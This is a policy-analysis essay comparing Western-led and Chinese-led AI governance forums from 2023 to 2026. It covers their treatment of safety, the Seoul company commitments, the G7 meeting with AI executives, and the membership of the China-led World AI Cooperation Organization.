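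It is hard to know how the scheme works in practice. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. The Center for American Progress says the scheme is voluntary in name only and amounts to de facto licensing, with the president effectively controlling when companies may release their most powerful models. If that is accurate, the US government controls these models much more tightly than the order's wording suggests, though this does not necessarily make them safer.

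CAISI's position is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that it agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, after similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Yet the June order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. By November CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an order replacing the term "AI" announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

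Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers more than cybersecurity. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. It also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

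Basu sees the accord as Washington's endorsement of self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Either way, the administration was now asking companies for safety controls after having treated safety as an obstacle.

But the order and the accord are both American measures, and neither came from an international forum. They are good evidence that the United States did not abandon safety, but they do not refute the claim about the forums. Western-led forums did give safety less prominence after 2024, and several dropped the word. Bias and misinformation lost the most prominence. Work on weapons and cyberattacks continued, and it became more urgent in Washington.

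### How Chinese-led forums took up safety

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China was already calling for tests based on the level of risk and for developers to keep AI under human control. One of the thirteen points in the 2025 Action Plan is about safety governance, including risk assessment, emergency response, sharing information about threats and building a widely accepted safety framework. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* interprets China's approach as a balance between economic development and social stability.

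At home, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a revised version a year later. The framework covers misuse and faults in AI systems, and also considers AI that escapes human control. It is non-binding guidance.

The main new institution is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, although China does not belong to their network. Singer and colleagues note that its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order. The English order suits foreign safety researchers better, and most of the association's work is with foreigners.

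CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its prominent members include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that CnAISDA did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself, although some of its members tested them separately. Its leaders claimed government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

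Singer and colleagues give two explanations for CnAISDA's creation. Some of its experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe and had spent years trying to get the risk onto China's agenda. The government probably supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. These motives are compatible, but they lead to different predictions. A government that mainly wanted to join those discussions could do so without imposing new tests on Chinese companies, and Singer and colleagues had not yet seen CnAISDA's work lead to substantial safety policies in China.

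WAIC gave AI safety more exposure in 2025, when its organizers gave a platform to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher who has often warned about the technology. Dawn reports that he compared the current situation to keeping a very cute tiger cub as a pet, where the worry is what happens when it grows up.

Smaller sessions at the 2026 conference dealt with controlling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, heard participants discuss whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers throughout their working lives. China's internet regulator also released an initiative on governing agents. These are practical questions about machines that companies already sell, and they concern product safety and public order more than catastrophe.

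Xi's speech attracted the most attention. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control. He also wanted governments to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when Xi mentioned loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a CnAISDA member, also invited organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating the large general-purpose models that AI products depend on. It made the invitation at a UN summit in Geneva, as Tanner and colleagues report, rather than through a Chinese-led forum.

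### How seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk

Specialists on China disagree about what Xi's words mean. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful" change. She says Chinese officials paid little attention to the safety of large general-purpose models while those models lagged behind American ones, because regulating the products built on them seemed sufficient. As Chinese companies catch up, she argues, the government has more reason to worry about the models themselves and to persuade foreign customers that it takes their safety seriously. Business Report's *The US and China diverge* makes a similar point, but adds that China has generally regarded AI as manageable and its benefits as greater than its risks.

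Arcesati is more cautious and does not find clear evidence that China's leaders share the concern about *alignment*, making an AI system's goals match what people want. Xi referred to "inherent" risks, which might mean flaws in the models. But an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal suggested a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI. A government could support that idea without expecting an AI system to turn against its makers.

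Domestic rules would be better evidence than another speech. Lu says China still imposes only modest requirements on general-purpose models and concentrates on how people use them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects this to change, with more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish, but she also notes that Xi renewed his support for open-source AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them if somebody later finds a dangerous capability. China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to accept that risk, because free models help spread its technology abroad.

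Other parts of the speech also cast doubt on a turn towards safety. Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an apparent reference to American technology restrictions. His concrete offers were 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with six regional and international groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, none of which was specifically about making AI safer.

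WAICO has a similar emphasis. Xi presented it as a way to promote both AI development and AI governance, and Schaefer sees it partly as a way to get developing countries to adopt Chinese systems. WAICO may eventually work on safety, but it has no safety programme yet.

Other governments also focus on capacity-building. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments as a group ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China may have chosen WAICO's emphasis because many governments wanted it. Capacity can also help with safety, since a regulator without trained staff or computing power can do little testing.

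Overall, Chinese-led forums have moved towards safety, most clearly in what officials say and in the attention they give to experts. They have done much less to create safety institutions or requirements.

### A partial convergence

The evidence suggests that the two sides partly converged rather than traded places, and that their tone changed more than their practice. The table shows which risks some of the main texts and bodies named.

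| Text or body | Everyday harms | National security | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Bias, privacy | Biological threats | Models that copy themselves |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Discrimination, privacy | Misuse by terrorists and criminals | AI to stay under human control |
| British institute after renaming (2025) | Fraud, child abuse images, but not bias | Weapons, cyberattacks | Included, according to a minister |
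| CAISI's announced focus (2025) | None named | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not named |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None named | Cyberattacks | Not named |
| Xi's WAIC speech (2026) | Abuse in general | Malicious use, but also "overstretching" of the concept | Named directly |

In 2023 the two sides were closer than the claim that they traded places suggests. China had endorsed human control of AI before the Bletchley summit and then backed the summit's declaration, so it was already concerned with more than development. The West's enthusiasm for growth was not new either. Kraus describes the G7's early statements on AI, from 2016 to 2018, as mostly optimistic, so its 2025 statement was partly a return to an older position.

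The two sides have not traded places either. Chinese-led forums have not taken over the work that followed Bletchley, such as scientific reviews of catastrophic risk and joint testing by national institutes. Britain still backs the main review and coordinates the network of institutes. The development agenda remains strong in WAICO and has become stronger in the G7.

The claim that the two sides traded places fits best between February and July 2025, when Vance criticized the focus on safety in a speech in Paris, Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and China launched CnAISDA and published its Action Plan. It fits 2026 less well, because American officials became alarmed about models that could break into computer systems just as Xi was speaking more openly about loss of control. The two governments still had somewhat different concerns. The formal American tests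 were for cyber capabilities, while the Chinese government's idea of control also included public order and state authority.

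## Who takes part: states alone, or companies and civil society too

Governments can do little about the safety of advanced AI without the companies that build it. It is still an open question whether companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups should help write international rules. The governments behind Western-led forums usually say that all these groups should take part. The Chinese government also gives them a role, but one more clearly subordinate to the state's.

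### Two models and four roles

Multilateral governance is cooperation among three or more states under shared general principles, a definition Natorski takes from the political scientist John Ruggie. Multistakeholder governance, a term diplomats borrowed from internet governance, gives companies, researchers and civil society a role alongside states. Civil society means organizations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions.

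A forum can invite hundreds of companies and still leave every decision to governments, so it helps to separate four roles. A group *attends* if it is present, whether or not it speaks. It *advises* if it has a recognized way to draft or comment on a text. It *makes commitments* if it promises something about its own conduct. It *decides* if the forum cannot adopt a text without its agreement.

Natorski finds that in AI governance, governments generally choose the agenda, negotiate the final text and take responsibility for carrying it out, while other groups contribute mostly during early consultations.

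### Advising the OECD

The OECD takes outside advice through permanent bodies. Business at OECD represents national business federations, the Trade Union Advisory Committee represents unions, and the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council represents campaign groups and researchers on digital policy. These bodies can comment on drafts and take part in many committee meetings, but member governments adopt the texts.

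Advice can still be influential. The experts who prepared the first draft of the OECD's 2019 AI principles had no vote on the final wording, but a first draft influences what negotiators later argue about.

GPAI's steering committee included people from outside government. Velasco and colleagues warn that such a committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental participants are only token members.

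### What companies promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made their own commitments. The first 16 signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and one Chinese company, Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which committed each company to publish a safety framework, or plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models, before the Paris summit in February 2025.

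Each company promised to assess its models before releasing them, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below those thresholds. If it could not reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging these risks.

These commitments left companies with more power than an advisory seat would give them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. If two companies found that their models would give equal help to someone making a biological weapon, one could release its model and the other hold back without either necessarily breaking its commitments.

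Not every signatory published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies had joined by December 2025, bringing the total to 20, and that 12 had published frameworks. Signatories missing from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include Mistral and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

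The published frameworks also fall short of the promises. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight gave conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the 12 a median score of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

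An earlier agreement had shown the risk of relying on promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to give the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The Seoul commitments helped establish a practice that lawmakers could later require. California now obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice contains similar provisions. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, still thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked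 numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear final decision-maker. The timing suggests companies took the legal deadlines more seriously than the one they had agreed to at Seoul.

### Executives at the G7 lunch

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with the heads of AI companies in Évian. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) counted 11 executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported 12 invitations, one of them to the founder of India's Sarvam AI.

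The G7 normally hears from companies through the Business 7, an official group that presents business views to the leaders. Formal sessions with executives during the summit itself are much rarer. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) identifies only one earlier example, a 2011 meeting with internet executives at Deauville, also under a French presidency.

Amodei and Hassabis proposed to the leaders an American-led alliance to set AI rules, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). Altman wanted an international forum to develop standards for testing models. Chris Lehane, his company's head of global affairs, told reporters that governments and AI companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, led by the United States. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) notes that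 the other companies did not immediately comment, so Lehane's account could be flattering. However, Politico, drawing on accounts from five people in the room, also found broad support for common standards. French President Emmanuel Macron said the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define them.

Axios' *New global order* (2026) exaggerated in describing the executives as "treated as peers" and their companies as the equivalent of nation-states. Five days before the lunch, the US government had cut off EU citizens' access to Anthropic's latest models, and Amodei attended with no power to reverse that decision. The executives gave advice, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

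They may have influenced the agenda, though. In September, Canada's AI minister said he had discussed a new AI safety organization with foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). G7 digital ministers met on 20 October, and their chair issued a statement on the safety of the most advanced AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that one option was a high-level expert group. A further statement followed on 9 November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which refers to the benefits of AI for "our nations". Governments had their own reasons for alarm by then, so it is hard to say how much of this resulted from the lunch.

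One of the guests, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, distrusted the plan. He told Politico that owning and enforcing standards was the way for a company to become "unassailable" in other countries. He thought American companies were asking everyone else to trust standards they would write at home and then export. Mistral competes with those companies, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that helps design a test can favour methods it already uses, and its rivals then have to pay to catch up.

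### How Chinese proposals treat non-state groups

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and 2025 Action Plan give states the leading role but also include other participants. The Initiative addresses its proposals mainly to countries, but it also encourages multiple stakeholders to play an active part in building consensus. The Action Plan goes a little further, supporting governance platforms open to many kinds of participants and encouraging AI companies from different countries to talk to one another. Natorski's summary of the Initiative as making countries the only actors in international cooperation on AI is therefore too strong.

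Two UN resolutions from 2024 show the difference in emphasis more clearly. China's resolution asks states to build up AI capacity and gives other groups a supporting role, mostly through technical and financial help. The American resolution also invites those groups to contribute to regulation and governance, though neither resolution gives them decision-making power.

Like China, many developing countries prefer states to be in charge. During talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, the G77 and China insisted on a "States-led process" with full and equal participation for all states. The G77 is a large coalition of developing countries.

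### Companies, universities and associations at WAIC

WAIC attracts many people from outside government. Before the 2026 conference, officials announced more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches, according to Tanner and colleagues. The programme includes an academic conference. But five central government bodies, including the foreign, industry and education ministries, organized WAIC with the city of Shanghai.

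Samm Sacks, writing for DigiChina, reported that companies had booths in a crowded exhibition hall, while officials and academics gave the leadership speeches in a separate building across the street. She describes those speeches as signals that companies interpret and may benefit from following. The main policy documents also came from the government. China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation, and its internet regulator helped produce the initiative on AI agents.

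Chinese companies still matter a great deal to their government's diplomacy. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize suggested that China had done more to build capacity through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. A ministry in a poor country can download a Chinese model and adapt it without waiting for WAICO to start a programme.

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed a set that closely resembles the Seoul text. Singer (2025) compares the two in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Both commit companies to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in models before release and to be open about what models can and cannot do. The Chinese version says more about data security and open-source models, but does not share Seoul's focus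 on thresholds that companies should not cross. Singer suggests such limits may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show support for the industry.

The organizers were not independent of the Chinese government. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort under the guidance of the industry ministry, and a think tank within the ministry announced the result. The line between experts and the state is similarly blurred in the China AI Safety and Development Association.

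These ties make the associations poor substitutes for independent civil society, because an association close to a ministry is badly placed to tell the public that the ministry is wrong. The ties may also make company promises more effective, since such an association can more easily turn industry practice into regulation, much as California did with safety frameworks. Singer points out that the alliance's recommendations and industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 later formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

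### Where the contrast breaks down

If multistakeholder governance requires sharing decisions, the AI summits do not qualify. Only governments backed the Bletchley Declaration, and the leaders' declaration from Seoul was in the name of ten countries and the EU, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies made their promises in a separate document. China's participants at Seoul, however, included academics, civil society and leading companies, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

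Western governments sometimes exclude companies and civil society from AI negotiations. Experts, companies and civil society groups took part in the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but governments then held the most sensitive negotiations behind closed doors, without observers. The United States had requested this because it did not want to reveal countries' positions.

Forums that admit companies do not always admit civil society. Just before Bletchley, the Trades Union Congress and more than 100 other organizations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalized the communities and workers most affected by AI. Published accounts of the lunch at Évian mention political leaders, officials and executives, but no union or campaign group. The leaders there heard directly from companies about standards for those companies' own products, although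 civil society might not have been invited even if the executives had been left out.

Plans for future summits could make this imbalance permanent. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues propose a core track on advanced AI that would include leading AI companies, as observers if only countries can be members. A second track, on using AI in the public interest, would be open to a wider range of participants. A campaign group worried about dangerous models could easily be placed in this second track, which focuses on benefits. Two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, though the memo says that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

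In practice, governments make the formal decisions on both sides. The two sides differ more in whether non-state groups can criticize a government openly. Access Now and other civil society organizations said publicly that the American-sponsored UN resolution did not reflect "a true multistakeholder model". The Chinese associations can advise officials and organize companies, but they depend too heavily on the state to offer that kind of public criticism.

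### The case for each model

The best argument for including companies is that they know the most about their models and are the ones who have to change them. Velasco and colleagues argue that inviting companies makes discussions more technically relevant and companies more likely to carry out what a summit agrees. Excluding them strengthens the position of states but may produce rules that nobody knows how to apply.

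The argument for including civil society groups is different because they rarely control the technology. They know about harms that companies may prefer to overlook and that governments may cause. Governments also have priorities that other people do not share. In the 2026 UN consultations, governments ranked capacity-building above safety, so consulting only them would have produced a different list of priorities.

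Unequal power is the main difficulty with the multistakeholder model. Large companies can afford to attend every meeting, while a small charity may struggle to attend one. Power is also unequal between countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, according to UN panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. A forum that reserves seats for the companies with the most advanced models mostly gives extra representation to the two countries that already have the most influence.

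In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, Tom Wheeler wants G7 leaders to accept the executives' offer on standards, but only if government and civil society help write them and the standards are enforceable. This would address the risk of companies writing their own rules. It would do less for countries outside the G7, which would still have to live with standards that others had written.

A state-led forum treats countries more equally, since Kenya and the United States can each have one seat, whatever their companies are worth. Accountability is also clearer, at least in democracies, where voters can remove a government that signs a bad agreement but cannot remove the head of an AI company.

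That argument is much weaker where people cannot remove their government, or where the government itself is causing the harm. If a state uses AI to track an ethnic minority, the diplomat who represents that minority in a states-only forum works for the government that is tracking it. Letting outside groups advise would help, as long as that government does not choose them.

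## Which countries may join and which have joined

Giving every state one seat is fair only to the states that can join. Some AI forums admit governments that share certain political values. Others select for technical capability, limit membership to one region, let a host decide whom to invite, or admit any state that wants to join. Most combine these rules, and participation does not always follow the official rule.

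### How each forum admits members

GPAI has the clearest test of shared values. In 2020, its founders tied the partnership to human rights and "shared democratic values", which Guey and colleagues say made joining "a declaration of political kinship".

Countries can join the OECD or adhere only to its AI principles. Joining takes years of reviews and the agreement of every existing member, and candidates must show a commitment to democracy and a market economy. Adhering to the principles is far easier and does not require membership. Guey and colleagues classify the principles as "capability-gated", although a test of values describes the requirements for OECD membership at least as well.

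The international network of AI safety institutes is a better example of admission by capability. Its members are technical bodies, so a government needs an institute or a similar office to take part. Kenya is a member, so a country does not have to be rich or build the most advanced models to join.

The African Union and ASEAN write their AI strategies for their own regions, but some countries outside Europe can sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, as the United States did in 2024.

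The G7 has no application procedure, and its members decide whom to invite. Membership in its Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is much less restricted. Laos and Vietnam, both one-party states, belong to the group even though the Hiroshima documents refer to democratic values. The G7 evidently wants the group's members to support the process but does not require them to be democracies.

The host of each AI summit decides which countries to invite. Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley caused a dispute within the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation. Sunak replied to critics that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China attended and backed the declaration, but was not in the smaller group of governments that discussed safety testing with companies on the second day.

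China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, but that page is a secondary summary that relies heavily on a Chinese research institute. The official account of the signing, Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes the agreement's aims and principles but not how new members join. The best evidence of openness is that China's Foreign Ministry was still inviting more countries to join in November, as 曹 and 孙 reported.

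China's offer clearly suited the many countries outside existing AI forums. In 2024 a UN advisory body compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that most countries, mainly in the Global South, took part in none of them, while the G7 countries took part in all seven. The comparison predates WAICO, so it is now a historical baseline.

### The Guey study

Guey and colleagues published their draft in June 2026, a month before the first countries signed the WAICO agreement. They compared fifteen instruments and institutions. Eight were Western-led or European:

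- the OECD principles
- GPAI
- the Hiroshima Process
- the Bletchley summit
- the Seoul summit
- the network of safety institutes
- the Council of Europe treaty
- the EU's AI Act

Two of the forums and documents were Chinese, the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The others were UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel, a statement by the BRICS group of large emerging economies, the African Union's strategy and ASEAN's guide.

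The researchers recorded how each forum admits members and rated its breadth from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal). They also scored how developed its institutions were and calculated the orientation index discussed earlier, which adds sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts rights and safety.

The EU's AI Act, for example, has a published total of −2 on the index, the lowest possible. That total is possible only with scores of 0 each for sovereignty, development and openness, and 1 each for rights and safety.

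(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2

Other totals are harder to interpret. WAICO's +2 could mean full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, with half marks each for rights and safety, or full marks for sovereignty and development and zero for everything else. The published table gives only totals, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers saw any concern for rights in WAICO's design.

The paper's main finding is that only WAICO and China's Initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Western-led bodies tend to have limited membership and negative orientation scores. The BRICS statement and the African Union strategy have positive scores but belong to limited groups. Since the Initiative is a statement and not an organization, WAICO would be the first standing body to combine universal membership with this emphasis.

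How distinctive the position is depends on some close scoring decisions. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, and its orientation score is +1, compared with +1.5 for China's Initiative. Half a point is the smallest step in the coding, so a different judgement about one principle could put the two level. This makes the lack of testing with independent coders more serious.

The researchers consider another possible rival, the International Telecommunication Union, which has near-universal membership and works on closing the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency within the UN system and does not make general rules for AI. This is reasonable but, as they accept, it makes WAICO's claim to novelty fairly narrow.

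A more serious problem is that the breadth scores do not measure how many countries take part. Bletchley gets 0.60 with 28 countries, while the OECD principles, which had 47 adherents by 2024, get 0.50. WAICO gets the maximum of 1, although it was a proposal that no country had yet formally joined. The table also lists the entry rule for the summits and the BRICS statement as "club", a term the coding instructions never define.

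### Who signed the WAICO agreement

TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the ceremony on 16 July 2026. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names 28 of the 29 countries that signed that day, omitting Pakistan, which the official report of the ceremony mentions. Fudan University names the eight countries that followed at the end of the month.

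| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (probably the Democratic Republic), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
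| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

This list helps explain why China counted 38 founding members in November. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, counted 12 Asian countries among the first 29. The names add up to 12 only if China is one of them, so the July figure of 29 already included China. Most likely, one more country signed between August and November. The Foreign Ministry's statement did not name it, so the comparisons below use the 37 known signatories.

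Reuters and ART, Cameroon's telecommunications regulator, both counted ten African countries in the first group, and the number rose to 13 when Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed. Reports disagree about only one name, Congo. ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa Endorses New Global AI Cooperation Platform* lists the Democratic Republic of Congo, while Starr writes only "Congo", which could also mean the neighbouring Republic of the Congo. The more specific name is probably right, but neither article is an official list. The overlaps below are the same either way, because neither country belongs to the OECD, GPAI or Pax Silica.

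Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, had 24 members in July. Kazakhstan is the only one that also signed the WAICO agreement. No WAICO signatory is an OECD member, although Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles. The three signatories that belong to GPAI are Brazil, Serbia and Senegal.

Some signatories have other ties to Western-led forums. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya backed the Bletchley Declaration, and Serbia and Georgia have applied to join the EU.

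India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS alongside China and Russia, but none of them is a known signatory. About three-quarters of African countries have not signed, including Nigeria, the continent's most populous. Membership is much higher in Southeast Asia, where seven of ASEAN's 11 countries have joined. Of the other four, Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica.

### Testing the predictions

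Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's membership would lean towards developing countries that are mostly absent from Western-led bodies, and would overlap little with GPAI's. They also expected WAICO to impose no political condition on entry.

The membership does lean towards developing countries. Starr notes that only four of the first 29 signatories appeared in the top 30 of an index of national AI capacity by the British company Tortoise Media: China (2nd), Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th). Brunei and Oman, which are wealthy oil producers, are among the exceptions. Still, this was not a very risky prediction, because China had spent a year presenting WAICO as an answer for the Global South, and most countries are developing ones.

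The prediction about political conditions has held so far, though the evidence is thinner. The official summary mentions no requirement to hold elections or protect particular rights, and the members range from Brazil, a democracy, to Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. The summary could have left out a condition, however, so only the agreement's admission clause could confirm that there is none.

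WAICO shares three of its 37 members with GPAI, which is not far from what chance would produce. GPAI has 28 member countries, plus the EU, and a random group of 37 of the UN's 193 countries would include about five of them. The difference from chance is much clearer for the OECD, which has 38 members. A random group of 37 countries would include about seven of them, and WAICO includes none.

Twenty-two of GPAI's 28 countries are also in the OECD, and none of those 22 signed the WAICO agreement. Of the other six, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed it, while Argentina, India and Singapore joined Pax Silica.

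Guey and colleagues expected a small overlap to reflect "states on opposite sides of the field" choosing for themselves. This fits the OECD countries well. But half of GPAI's members outside the OECD were willing to belong to both bodies, so GPAI's values test did not commit them to one side. Six countries are too few to support a general rule, and Pax Silica deals with supply chains, not general AI governance. Even so, OECD membership predicts which countries stayed out of WAICO better than GPAI membership does.

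### Open on paper and open in practice

If any state may join WAICO and rich democracies stay away, the simplest explanation is that they do not want to join. An open organization can still attract a narrow group of members. Germany or Japan would gain little from WAICO's focus on building capacity in the Global South, and joining would lend support to a Chinese diplomatic project.

The countries that joined gave varied reasons. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes the Ethiopian technology ministry on its commitment to digital transformation. An Indonesian deputy minister wants fairer access to technology. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said Moscow hopes to use its membership to promote Russian AI abroad. None of these aims requires a government to reject the OECD principles or the AI summits. Starr reports that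 Indonesia's coordinating economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

But self-selection is only part of the explanation, because China also had some influence over which countries could choose to join. Guey and colleagues mention reports about which regions the invited countries came from, so at least some founders were probably invited. China may have approached the governments most likely to agree. In that case, the founding list reflects China's choices as well as the members', and later applications will be better evidence of how open the organization is.

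Outside pressure also affects which countries join. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, thinks Washington and Beijing have become more willing to press Southeast Asian countries in public. He warned that presenting the two memberships as a binary choice could force governments into decisions that displease one power or the other (NTU, 2026). A country may therefore stay out of WAICO for fear of an American reaction, or join to avoid disappointing China. Kazakhstan belongs to both, but a country that depends more on American chips or security guarantees might find this harder.

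Taiwan has no realistic prospect of joining as a "sovereign state" because Beijing regards it as part of China. Many other intergovernmental bodies also exclude Taiwan, but its exclusion is especially important for AI because it is among the world's three largest net exporters of AI-related hardware, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Starr.

The lack of a values test has advantages and disadvantages. Guey and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a club stays cohesive by accepting fewer members, while an open organization gains breadth by accepting vaguer shared principles. A values test can also shut out people who had no say in how their government behaves. Sudanese hospitals could use help with AI regardless of who governs the country. But WAICO's help will reach those hospitals through the Sudanese government, and a government that abuses its citizens can use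 the same training and equipment to watch them.

WAICO's membership is not yet unusually broad. It has 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, while the Hiroshima Friends Group, sponsored by a seven-country club, has 54. However, joining a friends group is much easier and takes less commitment than signing a treaty, and many of the 38 may still have to ratify the agreement.

A stronger test of WAICO's openness would be an application from a government Beijing would prefer to exclude, such as a close American ally that wanted to argue about human rights as a member. No such government is known to have applied.

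## How much developing countries set the agenda

A country can belong to a forum and still have little influence over it. At WAICO's launch in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat is only the first of five steps towards control over a forum's agenda:

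1. *Being invited*: the country is in the room and can speak.
2. *Having a vote*: it has a formal say in whether the forum adopts a text.
3. *Proposing items*: it can add a subject to the agenda.
4. *Drafting text*: it writes the first version or manages the negotiations over later ones.
5. *Controlling money or staff*: it helps decide what the forum pays for and whom it employs.

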